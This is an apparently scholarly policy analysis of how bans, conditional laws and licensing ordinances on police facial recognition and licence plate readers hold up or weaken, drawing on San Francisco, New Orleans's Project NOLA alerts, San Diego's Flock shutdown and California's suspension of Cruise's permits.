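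San Francisco's current ban is less clear about results from other agencies. It covers information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". A lawyer for the police could argue that a result from Daly City's computer does not count. But the ordinance has an exception for results that arrive by accident, which would serve little purpose if the ban did not cover outside results. The police have conceded that the searches other agencies ran for them were violations. A future department might not concede this, and removing the quoted words would avoid the argument.

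A ban could cover bulletins by defining a "request" to include sending an image of a face to any agency the sender has reason to expect will search it. The sender could also mark each bulletin "no facial recognition". Recipients outside the city could ignore the instruction, but officers could no longer say that a result was unexpected.

Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts noted that police can struggle to find out where a tip came from. A ban could require officers to ask where a tip came from and record the answer before acting on a name. It could also stop prosecutors from using evidence that depends on a banned search, as far as state law permits. Detectives would then have their own reason to obey, because a banned search could ruin the case.

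Portland, Maine, shows that a ban can include penalties. Its council passed a ban in August 2020, and voters replaced it with a stronger version that November. The new version lets people sue over illegal searches of their faces and sets minimum damages of $1,000, so victims do not have to prove how much harm a search caused. The city's rules also barred the council from amending the voters' version for five years.

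Stricter drafting carries a political risk. If the FBI identified a suspected kidnapper by facial recognition and the local police could not use the name, the ban would probably not survive the news coverage. An exception for unsolicited results in emergencies would reduce that risk, especially if the police had to disclose each use within days. Vermont's narrow exception for child sexual exploitation suggests that a ban can make exceptions for the most difficult cases and otherwise stay in force. San Francisco more urgently needs a way for someone other than the police to find out when a search has happened.

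### Restrictions in 2026

New limits on facial recognition appeared in 2026 after several years with very few. Milwaukee's police gave up the technology "for now" after public opposition. The department had been considering giving a company, Biometrica, 2.5 million mugshots in exchange for free access to its software. Because the decision is department policy, the police can reverse it without a council vote. Syracuse, New York, also adopted a ban in 2026. Two cases don't establish a trend, but they show that public alarm can still produce restrictions after the protests of 2020 have faded.

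Immigration enforcement has become a larger part of that alarm. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, the coalition behind the city's ordinance warned in 2019 that face surveillance would "entangle people with ICE", the federal immigration agency. The warning seemed much more plausible in July 2025, when it emerged that police in San Francisco and Oakland had shared licence plate reader data with federal agencies, apparently in violation of state law.

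Concern that local police search results could reach federal immigration agents gives bans a kind of supporter they lacked in 2022. Residents who trust the local police may still object to the tool for this reason. Immigrants who fear deportation also have a more immediate stake in a ban than people who might someday be falsely matched. If policy feedback helps sustain bans at all, it may do so through groups like these. A local ban can't stop ICE from using its own software, but it can keep a city from running searches and creating records that ICE might obtain.

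But alarm has not protected San Francisco's other safeguards. A year after the data sharing came to light, the supervisors voted for an ordinance making surveillance audits less frequent. Three of the four who voted against it had objected to its surveillance provision or to the bundling of so many changes. A proposal to lift the facial recognition ban would have attracted far more attention than the audit change, which was one line in 362 pages.

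The alarm may have a clearer effect after January 1, 2027, when a simple majority of the Board will be able to amend Proposition E's rules on drones and street cameras. Supervisors could then state that the facial recognition ban applies to both, or confirm that police drones may use facial recognition.

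## How conditional use works, and how its conditions weaken

Most states that restrict police use of facial recognition have set conditions instead of banning it. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counted 15 states with some limit at the end of 2024, up from a dozen in 2022. Minnesota, New Hampshire and Oregon restrict only the use of facial recognition with body cameras. The other 12 go further, but they regulate different steps of a search, and no state regulates every step strictly.

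### One search from request to penalty

Suppose a detective has a shop camera image of an unknown man robbing the till. In six states, the detective must first check whether the crime is serious enough to justify a search. Vermont has the shortest list. It allows searches only in cases of child sexual exploitation, so the detective could not run one there. Maryland's 2024 law lists the permitted crimes, so the police can't add one without the legislature.

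The detective may then have to meet a legal standard. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first states to require a warrant. Massachusetts requires a court order, which has a lower standard than a warrant. Maine requires probable cause but not a judge's approval. Laperruque, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that requiring a warrant puts little burden on the police in a case like this robbery. The picture shows the man committing the crime, so it supplies the probable cause. The same requirement would stop the police from identifying everyone at a protest.

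Montana's threshold is the strictest. Police must show probable cause that the person they want to identify committed, witnessed or was the victim of a serious crime. But Laperruque worries that police could use one assault at a large protest as a pretext for identifying dozens of bystanders as witnesses. Utah's warrant rule has broader exceptions. It exempts airports, courthouses, public schools, police buildings and critical infrastructure, and it doesn't apply when police have documented a reasonable suspicion that a specific person threatens to commit a violent felony.

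Accounts of Washington's 2020 law differ on whether police need a warrant to use facial recognition. Insurance Journal's *Washington Governor Signs Facial Recognition Law Curbing Use* (2020) reported that agencies would need one to run scans except in an emergency, but Laperruque does not list Washington among the states with such a rule. The statute requires a warrant for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification and persistent tracking, but not for comparing a single still image with a database, so the detective with the robbery picture could search without a judge's approval. The ACLU of Maine contrasted Maine's law with Washington's, which Microsoft had backed and which authorizes police statewide to use the technology.

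Colorado and Virginia require the software itself to meet a standard. Virginia's is the most exact, requiring a score of at least 98% on a federal test. Washington's law also requires that outsiders be able to test the software.

A person has to review the candidates the software returns. In Washington and Colorado, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome must review any decision that has legal effects. Louisiana has no such statute, but its state police follow a demanding procedure for New Orleans detectives. Several employees of the state's analysis centre must independently agree on a match before the centre sends it, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

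If the centre sends a name, the detective needs other evidence before making an arrest. Seven states say that a match can't be the sole basis for an arrest. This safeguard is weak because a witness's identification of the matched man in a line-up formally counts as other evidence, even though the witness saw his photograph only because of the match.

Five states require prosecutors to tell the defendant about the facial recognition search. New Jersey's rule is the hardest to undo. It comes from a 2023 appellate ruling, *New Jersey v. Arteaga*, based on the constitutional right to see evidence that might help the defence, so legislators can't repeal it by an ordinary vote. Notice also lets a defence lawyer ask about the quality of the probe image, any editing of it and the other people on the candidate list, a list that Willie Allen Lynch, a defendant in Florida, never received.

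Some conditions apply after the search. Virginia requires departments to publish yearly figures on their use of the software, and an officer who misuses it can be charged with a misdemeanour. Maine makes results obtained in breach of its law inadmissible in court, which gives detectives a reason to comply even if nobody would prosecute them.

| Condition | States at the end of 2024 | Strictest version |
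|---|---|---|
| Serious crimes only | Six: Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont | Vermont, for one type of crime |
| Warrant, court order or probable cause | Four: Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah | Montana |
| Testing or accuracy standard | Two: Colorado, Virginia | Virginia |
| Match not the sole basis for arrest | Seven: Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington | Similar in all seven |
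| Notice to the defendant | Five: Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington | New Jersey |

Montana has four of the five conditions in the table, more than any other state. The average among the 12 states is two. A state can therefore have the country's strictest rule at one step and no rule at the next. Virginia tests the software but doesn't require a warrant, while Utah requires a warrant but has no accuracy standard.

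### Detroit's settlement

The strictest rules on what happens after a match come from a lawsuit that Robert Williams and the ACLU brought against Detroit, which the city settled in 2024. Williams was the first person known to have been wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. As Laperruque describes the settlement, Detroit police need evidence that corroborates a match before they can put the person in a photo line-up. They must use a different photograph from the one the software returned, and they can't tell the witness that there was a match. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks before they use it, and defendants must be told that police used it and how.

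These rules address the weakness in the "sole basis" laws. In the robbery case, the detective would need something like a phone record or a fingerprint before showing a witness the matched man's face. Because many of the known wrongful arrests involved line-ups, a rule about line-ups could prevent more errors than a higher accuracy threshold.

The settlement is also harder to loosen than a city ordinance, because Detroit made it with an opponent and can't rewrite it alone. But it binds only one department, and it came too late for Porcha Woodruff, who spent ten hours in jail after her wrongful arrest. A judge later dismissed her lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

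Other departments could copy the rules without being sued. An undated draft of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would forbid a line-up unless detectives had other evidence against the suspect. It would also forbid an arrest based only on a match and a line-up.

### How the state laws have lasted

None of the 15 states is known to have repealed its limits since 2024. California had already left the group when its body-camera moratorium expired in January 2023. Utah, which already limited use to serious crimes, added the warrant requirement in 2024. Maryland's new law passed unanimously that year with the approval of the Security Industry Association, which called its requirements broadly in line with the industry's own principles, according to Biometric Update's *Maryland bill on police use of facial recognition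 is ‘strongest law’*.

Later counts cover different kinds of laws, so the differences between them aren't evidence of repeals. The Security Industry Association counted 13 states in December 2025, two fewer than Laperruque. It counted only laws specifically about facial recognition, which would exclude New Jersey's court ruling and might exclude some of the narrower rules. ID Tech's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025) put the number at nearly two dozen that August, but it included laws on commercial use.

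Nine states have statutes that set conditions on police searches in general: Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah, Virginia and Washington. By December 2026 those statutes had existed for a combined total of about 44 years, with no known repeal. That record is better than the bans' one repeal in 133 years, but it is very weak evidence that conditional laws last longer. If conditional laws had the same repeal rate as bans, there would be about a 72% chance of seeing no repeals in 44 years. Even if the true rate were 8% a year, there would be a 3% chance of seeing none. The comparison is also uneven, because most of the bans are city ordinances, which are easier to repeal than state statutes.

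Amendments are harder to track than repeals because a clause that adds a few crimes to a list can pass with little press coverage. The known changes since 2022 have mostly made state rules stricter, which doesn't fit the prediction that conditions will loosen steadily once a legislature allows some use.

States were still considering both bans and conditional rules in 2026. A Minnesota bill introduced in February would ban all use of facial recognition by state and local agencies, according to Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition* (2026). A Hawaii bill, which went to committees in January, would forbid police to use biometric surveillance unless they met certain conditions, according to Civil Beat's *SB 2049* (2026).

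Sources disagree about which states forbid live facial recognition. The Washington Post named Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for EPIC, added Maine and Utah. But according to Laperruque, Utah's exemptions appear to let police scan crowds in some cases. The disagreement matters because a police department that reads the exemptions closely may find that an apparent ban allows some live use.

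### What New Orleans's reports showed

Officers can ignore a statute while its text stays the same. Police conduct under conditional rules is best documented in New Orleans. When the city replaced its ban in 2022, the council required quarterly reports on how often police requested searches, whom they were looking for and whether an arrest followed.

The first search under the new policy took place on October 21, 2022, in a shooting case. Politico, which analysed nearly a year of requests, quoted the result: "Unable to match, low quality photo." Verite News reported that the police made 15 requests in the first nine months. Officers cancelled one because they had identified the suspect by other means, and the department refused another because the policy did not permit searches for identity fraud.

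The requirement for other evidence seems to have worked too. After one match, detectives arrested a different man and noted that the "match's subject was not in the area during the homicide". A department that treated matches as proof might have arrested the wrong person. All 15 requests concerned Black suspects, 14 men and one woman, which gave critics reason to worry about who would be harmed by any errors.

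A federal audit covering 2023 found 19 requests and only one match that helped investigators, according to ASIS International. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to make more requests because results were too slow and rarely included a match.

Rafael Goyeneche, president of the city's Metropolitan Crime Commission, a private watchdog group, replied that rare use was partly intentional. In WWL's *Is NOPD's use of facial recognition software a bust?*, he called the software "a tool of last resort" and credited the rules for the department's lack of false arrests. The record up to then supported that claim. Agaro attributes the wrongful arrest of Randal Reid, a Georgia man, to New Orleans police, but Verite News attributes what appears to be the same case to the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jefferson Parish.

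Many of the department's officers were receiving live facial recognition matches on their phones while the reports and the audit made its use of the technology look rare and careful.

### Alerts from a private network

The matches came from Project NOLA, a non-profit founded in 2009 by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer. It gathers video from more than 5,000 cameras at homes, businesses and churches, whose owners pay to join. About 200 of them can run facial recognition. Lagarde says the network added live matching in 2022, although some accounts say 2023.

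Each of those 200 cameras compares passing faces with "hot lists" of about 250 people. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR report, describes a computer voice that announces each match to staff, hundreds of times on busy days. Some people on the lists are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime. Police officers who had signed up through an app received an alert with a name and location and could go straight there.

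The city's procedure started with a detective's request, which required a crime from the list of 39, a form that served as a sworn statement, and a supervisor's approval. Live alerts skipped these steps because no detective had made a request. Project NOLA had no contract with the city. Individual officers downloaded the app and signed up themselves, Lagarde told Axios (*New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*, 2025).

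Biometric Update reported that at least 34 arrests followed the alerts and that none appeared in the department's reports to the council. Stanley (2026), an ACLU analyst, adds in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the people arrested did not learn that facial recognition had played a part.

The alerts' defenders pointed out that the 2022 ordinance forbade the police to use facial recognition as a surveillance tool but let them use evidence that someone else volunteered. Jason Williams, the district attorney who had helped write the original ban as a council member, compared Lagarde to a resident who sees a crime through the window and calls the police. The comparison works for a single tip, but it is much less convincing for officers who had installed an app to receive matches, because they had in effect asked for every alert in advance.

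Officers may have bypassed the official procedure partly because it was slow. A request to the state centre took time and usually failed, whereas a Project NOLA alert reached an officer's phone while the suspect was still in the street. Nobody has shown that the delays drove officers to Project NOLA, and live alerts would have appealed to them anyway. But conditions that slow lawful use give people more reason to bypass them, especially when nobody checks compliance.

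### The pause and the attempt to legalize live use

The Washington Post began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. A police captain then recognized that they might be a problem, and in April Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused them in the district that includes the French Quarter. The pause covered the whole city a few weeks later. Lagarde told Fox News that Kirkpatrick had earlier assured him the alerts complied with city policy. The newspaper published its investigation, *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), in May.

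Kirkpatrick said officers would receive no real-time alerts "until we know we are within the law", but supported the technology and asked the council to change the law. The alerts continued to reach the Louisiana State Police and federal agencies, which the city's ordinance does not bind.

Supporters soon had an example to cite when ten inmates escaped from the city's jail on May 16, 2025. Lagarde said the state police sent him the escapees' details at 10:35 that morning and the cameras found two of them in the French Quarter within ten minutes, which led to one arrest. The Metropolitan Crime Commission later wrote that both were captured quickly and quoted Lagarde's warning that pausing the alerts could lead to deaths.

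In June, council members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance to legalize live use of facial recognition. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that the ordinance would have raised the number of listed crimes from 39 to 49, ranging from murder to purse snatching. The police could have contracted with Project NOLA or built their own system. They could also have tracked people by characteristics such as clothing, which the city had banned since 2020. The proposal included reporting rules and banned arrests based on a match alone, but StateScoop judged that New Orleans police would still have had among the widest use of facial recognition in the country.

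The main obstacle was immigration enforcement. The proposal barred the police from using the data for that purpose, but a new state law, Act 399, made it a felony for local officials to intentionally refuse federal immigration agencies' requests for cooperation. Council member JP Morrell said he would vote no because an officer who obeyed the city's limit could go to jail under the state law. Green was not concerned and said he trusted the police and the oversight already in place.

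The council postponed the vote several times. Thomas, then running for mayor, later withdrew the ordinance, and a campaign spokesperson told Axios that it needed further study, including of the new state law. The 2022 conditions therefore stayed in place despite a direct attempt to loosen them, partly because a city can't promise that the information it collects will be used only as its own rules allow.

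### New Orleans in 2026

Police kept using Project NOLA after the pause began. In September 2025, the network cut off the department's remote access to its cameras because footage of a homicide scene had reached a television producer. The network restored access after Lagarde met Kirkpatrick on November 4, but live facial recognition alerts remained off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

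Emails from that month show that officers could still use the system another way. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer who had obtained thousands of pages of police records, found that officers were sending photographs to Lagarde so that the network could locate suspects. One officer wrote of a suspect, "I would like to get him on video prior to the robbery". Wollenweber told Stanley that the department had never ordered officers to stop.

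Lagarde's November 5 email telling a detective that he had "reactivated your account" is ambiguous, because he may have meant only the restored camera access. The photographs are stronger evidence, because an officer requests a search by sending a face to a facial recognition network and asking where the person is.

Wollenweber filed a complaint, but the department dismissed it, saying that such requests did not count as a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley calls this ludicrous, and it is hard to reconcile with the department's own procedure, under which detectives also send photographs to an outside body, the state centre, and wait for an answer. If asking Project NOLA is not use, asking the state centre may not be either, and the 2022 conditions would apply to almost nothing.

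Stanley presumes that the searches continued into 2026, but the emails Wollenweber obtained end in November 2025. In December, Lagarde told NPR that the network was still sending New Orleans police "unsolicited" tips when its cameras detected someone the department wanted. The 2022 ordinance still limits the police to searches after a crime, and the council is not known to have authorized live use since. Helena Moreno, who sponsored the 2022 safeguards, became mayor in January 2026.

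The police draft suggests that the rules might next allow more kinds of search while strengthening the safeguards after a match. It would let officers use facial recognition to locate a person, not just to identify one, if there was an arrest warrant, a missing person or a threat of serious injury. A lieutenant could also approve a search to locate someone in the investigation of any listed crime. The draft also includes the stricter rules on line-ups and would make officers record requests to any outside body.

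### Wider lists, unpunished breaches and approval by default

Lists of permitted uses have grown less than the theory of slippery exceptions predicts. New Orleans's list stayed at 39 crimes after the 2025 proposal failed, and Utah narrowed what its police could do. Adding to a list usually requires a public vote, and opponents can ask why the police need facial recognition to catch a purse snatcher.

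Breaches without a penalty did more damage in New Orleans, where officers bypassed the whole procedure for two years and the department then decided for itself that later requests were not a "use". A harsher penalty would not have helped, because the department never reached the question of punishment. In Virginia a breach is a misdemeanour, so a prosecutor can bring a charge, but prosecutors depend on police cooperation and may not want to. Maine excludes the evidence, which leaves the decision to a judge and gives the defence a strong reason to raise the breach. That only works if the defendant knows about the search, and Maine is not among the five states with a notice rule.

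Approval by default means a use continues unless somebody stops it. San Francisco wrote this into its rules for other police surveillance tools in 2024. In New Orleans the same thing happened without a change in the law. The council neither authorized Project NOLA nor clearly prohibited the police from using its tips, so the cameras kept scanning. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR, "I think we've defaulted to a private model." An ordinance bound the police to written conditions but left the network's owner free to choose whom to track.

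Conditions can also weaken when new technology falls outside them. The company Veritone sells Track, a tool that follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. The Marshall Project reported that most of the laws meant to restrain police identification technology don't apply to Track because it doesn't use biometric data. New Orleans's separate ban on tracking people by their characteristics would cover such a tool.

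### Whether reporting makes breaches visible

Defenders of conditional rules can answer that breaches are easier to find under a licence. A licence makes the police keep records, so its failures become public, while a ban may look cleaner only because nobody is counting the breaches. New Orleans gives this argument some support. The city council demanded figures, and the city learned from them that its searches rarely worked. Without those figures, the police could have gone on describing the software as essential.

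But the reports did not reveal the alerts, because they covered only requests and alerts are sent without one. A companion ordinance in 2022 also called for data on police requests for video from two government-run surveillance hubs, the city's camera centre and the state's analysis centre, The Lens reported. It did not list Project NOLA, which already had about 4,000 cameras and worked with the police. The breach came to light through a newspaper's public records requests, much as San Francisco's breaches of its ban did.

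Incomplete reports can make people less likely to suspect a breach. Goyeneche praised the rules in response to Politico's analysis in late 2023. Officers had been receiving live alerts for months by then, but anyone who relied on the official figures would have had good reason to agree with him.

In August 2026 the council also voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Reports of this kind would be more useful if the police did not control all the evidence behind them. Lagarde says he asks for a case number with every facial recognition request from law enforcement, and he has planned a website that would list the number of requests from each agency. The state centre presumably keeps records too. An auditor with access to both sets of records could compare them with the department's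 log, and any search missing from the log would be a breach or a reporting failure. The police would also have to log every match they received, including those they had not asked for, because "unsolicited" tips would otherwise still go unrecorded.

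## When permission is withdrawn: licence plate readers in San Diego and other cities

After New Orleans officers bypassed the conditions on facial recognition, the city council left those conditions unchanged. On November 16, 2026, San Diego's council went further and ended police use of automated licence plate readers, 11 months after voting to keep them.

A licence plate reader is a camera with software that reads the plate of each passing vehicle and records the time and place. Police can check plates against a list of wanted cars as they pass, or search the stored records later to see where a car has been. Like live facial recognition, the readers record everyone who goes by, though they identify cars rather than faces. Flock Safety, the company whose readers San Diego used, lets police departments share their records with each other, so a search in one city can cover cars photographed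 in many others.

### A review every year

San Diego wrote its licensing law because of an earlier set of cameras. About a decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which officials presented as a way to study traffic and parking. In 2018, police began using the streetlights' 3,000 cameras to investigate crimes, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant and refugee group that campaigned against the plate readers. After residents objected, the mayor ordered the cameras turned off in September 2020 until the city had an ordinance, Cities Today reported.

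The council gave the new law final approval in August 2022 (Wray, *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*, 2022). A department that wants a surveillance tool must hold community meetings, write an impact report and a use policy, and submit both documents to a Privacy Advisory Board. The council may then approve the tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, it will safeguard civil liberties, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance*, 2026). After approval, the department reports on the tool every year and the council votes on whether to continue using it.

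If the board does nothing for 90 days, the department can go straight to the council. But if the council has not approved an existing tool within four meetings of first considering it, the city must stop using it. By contrast, San Francisco's 2024 rules let the police continue using a tool unless the supervisors pass an ordinance against it.

City staff identified more than 300 existing technologies that had to go through this review, and none had completed it when the city extended its deadline. In 2024 the council narrowed the law so that databases and security cameras no longer needed public review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

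### The renewal of December 2025

In November 2023 the police won final approval for a five-year agreement with Ubicquia for 500 streetlight cameras, paired with Flock's plate readers, according to the City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023). Police began using the readers in 2024, and a configuration error soon let outside agencies search the city's data. Mayor Todd Gloria said the agencies were in California and had access briefly. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a digest of news reports, counts nearly 13,000 searches and lists Border Patrol and ICE among the agencies. Both accounts could be true, since federal agents also work in California.

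On November 5, 2025, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop using the readers until the police had fixed a list of problems. The board wrote in its memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), that neither the police nor Flock was complying with the ordinance. A second version of the memo, with the same date, recommended approval on condition that the police made the changes. KPBS, the local public broadcaster, reported the stricter version as the formal recommendation.

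The board's complaints were mostly about supervision and paperwork, not about officers tracking people improperly. It wanted Flock to certify in writing that there had been no access to the data beyond what was already reported, because the city had no practical way to check. Nobody at the city appeared to be reviewing Flock's security audits, and the one Flock supplied did not cover privacy. The police had also reported that the readers helped in 11 homicide cases, but not how many homicides there were in total.

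A week later, the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice. On December 9 the full council unanimously renewed 52 of the police department's 54 surveillance policies, but approved the streetlight cameras by six votes to two and the plate readers by only five to three, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The police said the readers had helped in more than 600 investigations. They also cited a 20% fall in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024, although thefts fell by nearly as much nationwide in 2024.

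Supporters cited the strict conditions as a reason for renewal. Councilman Raul Campillo said San Diego had one of the strongest use policies for the technology. He added that the policy offered more data protection than practically anyone in the room used in their own lives (Times of San Diego, 2025).

### From five votes to none

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board reviewed the police department's tools again on April 30, 2026. It accepted 53 and unanimously rejected continued use of the plate readers until the police addressed its recommendations (*Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026). By then, news outlets had reported a deal for another product, Flock Nova, which combines different kinds of police records. Residents at the meeting accused the city of signing the deal in secret. The city attorney answered that the agreement was only a trial and not a surveillance technology for the board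 to review. The 2024 amendment might have exempted Nova anyway if it counted as a database.

The council still kept the readers in the budget it passed in June, as Gotta (2026) reported in *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations*.

On October 13, Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, withdrew his support. He said many people worried that Flock cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. His switch gave opponents a majority (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). Eight days later, the budget committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). The full council still had to approve it, and the mayor could veto it (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*).

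A veto seemed quite possible. Gloria had said that month that limiting the readers amounted to "making life easier for criminals", and the opponents did not have the six votes out of nine needed to override him.

Then, on November 12, *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed that the police had used the readers in an internal investigation. Investigators had tracked an officer suspected of having a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim, as well as the victim. According to The Dispute Index, the August 2025 search did not show their cars near each other. The department said its policy allowed such searches and that it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations.

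Campillo, who had praised the policy the previous December, demanded that the city suspend the programme immediately. "My support has never been unconditional," he said. That gave the opponents their sixth vote. The next day Gloria promised to respect the council's decision. Council president Joe LaCava moved the annual review forward from December to November 16, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), which reproduces a KPBS report.

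The council voted seven to none, with two members absent, to rescind its authorization for the plate readers. In a second vote, it rescinded its authorization for the streetlight cameras. Gloria said afterwards that he would not veto either decision. By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators handling the shutdown, and on November 20 Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its service. PANA reported that San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers.

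This was a refusal under the licensing law, not a ban. The ordinance remains in force, and the police could apply for new readers by repeating the meetings, reports and votes. They would need the council's consent, unlike Milwaukee's police, who can end their own moratorium on facial recognition. But a refusal may not last. The city approved this network only about three years after the mayor switched off the first cameras, and has now switched it off too.

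### What the annual review contributed

The ordinance guaranteed opponents of the licence plate readers another vote within a year of their defeat in December 2025. Without it, they would first have had to persuade somebody to put the question on the agenda. The exact date mattered less, because the council took up the matter early, first in committee and then by bringing the review forward.

The compliance reports had less effect than supporters of licensing might hope. The board's findings persuaded neither the committee nor a majority of the council in 2025. The internal affairs search that changed Campillo's mind had taken place four months before the council's vote that year, but became a public issue only when a journalist reported it. Journalists had also uncovered the most serious breaches in New Orleans and San Francisco.

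Most of the pressure came from outside the licensing process. Opponents had already warned about immigration enforcement in December 2025 and lost, but Whitburn changed his position after ten more months of the federal crackdown. The order of events suggests that fear of immigration enforcement produced the majority, and that the internal affairs search then made it large enough to override a veto. The search also gave the mayor, who had supported the readers, a reason to stop defending them.

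The conditions on the licence plate readers at first helped the readers survive but later made them harder to defend. In 2025 a council member could answer fears about misuse by pointing to the policy. That answer became much less convincing once the police said the same policy let them track a domestic violence victim in a staff investigation. More than two years of routine use did not save the readers either, although policy feedback theory suggests that such use should build support.

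### Whether the contracts mattered more

Cities usually get plate readers under contracts, which they can cancel or decline to renew without any licensing law, so San Diego's ordinance might have been incidental. The city had switched off its first cameras in 2020, before the ordinance existed.

Events in other California cities support this explanation. Santa Cruz ended its contract with Flock in January 2026. In Mountain View, a police audit found unauthorized access to the city's data, and the police chief turned off all 30 cameras on February 2, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). Federal and state agencies had accessed the records without permission, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). The council voted unanimously on February 24 to end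 the contract, whereas San Diego kept its readers for well over a year after a similar failure.

An expiring contract can also force a decision, much as a renewal vote does. Albany, near Berkeley, rejected a replacement contract with Motorola on September 8, 2026, three days before its agreement with Flock ended. The Motorola contract would have reduced the number of cameras, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). Opponents only had to stop the council from approving a new contract, rather than repeal an existing measure.

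In San Diego, though, the five-year contract dated from November 2023 and had about two years left. The council had also declined to end the programme when it passed the budget in June. It finally rescinded its authorization under the ordinance during the annual review that the ordinance required. Still, the October committee vote was about cancelling the contract, and the full council could probably have ended the programme that way. The ordinance seems to have affected when the council voted and what it voted on more than whether the programme ended.

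Neither a contract nor a licensing law makes withdrawal likely by itself. KPBS counted 20 places that voted to disable, reject or terminate Flock technology in 2025, when the company was working with about 5,000 police agencies. Those 20 equal roughly 0.4% of the number of agencies, though some of them had never used the readers. News coverage of cancellations can make permission look far more likely to be withdrawn than it was.

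San Jose responded to the same fears by tightening its rules. In March 2026 its council voted unanimously to keep its 500 cameras but let police store the data for only 30 days, down from a year, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Nick Hidalgo, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the new safeguards but told San José Spotlight that outside agencies should need a warrant to search the data, according to an article carried by Local News Matters (2026).

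San Jose later had a scandal that was arguably worse than San Diego's. It fired an officer for allegedly using Flock data to help a relative find a domestic violence victim (Kirkwood, 2026, *San Jose officer fired for using Flock cameras*). A department can present such a case as one officer's crime and deal with it by firing him. San Diego's police couldn't do that, because their search was official and the department said it was within the rules. That may be part of why the search damaged the whole programme.

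Some councils were still approving readers in late 2026. Los Angeles went ahead with a three-month pilot in October after an attempt to add safeguards failed to get enough votes, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026). Imperial Beach, also in San Diego County, voted 4–0 to authorize four Flock cameras, the Miami Herald reported. Public alarm about immigration enforcement was common to much of California, so it can't explain on its own why some cities withdrew permission and others granted it.

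The council in Providence, Rhode Island, voted for a ban in December 2026 under threat of a mayoral veto. San Diego's opponents faced the same obstacle until Mayor Gloria gave way, because their council had to act to end the authorization. If the readers had needed the council's approval each year to remain lawful, a mayor could not have kept them by using a veto.

### California's suspension of Cruise

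A regulator can withdraw permission much faster than a council can. In California, companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars on public roads, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

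On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

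According to the department, the video that Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to play all of it but connection problems had interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

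The suspension had no end date, although Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. The company stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned the next month. It never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

The department had acted 22 days after the crash, without waiting for a renewal date or a legislative vote. It could also have restored the permits without a vote, which was a risk for opponents of driverless cars. The suspension applied only to Cruise. Its competitor Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand, whereas a ban on driverless cars would have stopped both companies.

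## Expiry dates and postponed start dates

California's ban on facial recognition with police body cameras ended on January 1, 2023, because the legislature had written that date into the law and the ban's supporters couldn't get enough votes to remove it. Ending the ban required no new decision, whereas San Diego's council had to vote to withdraw the police's plate readers and a regulator had to suspend Cruise's permits.

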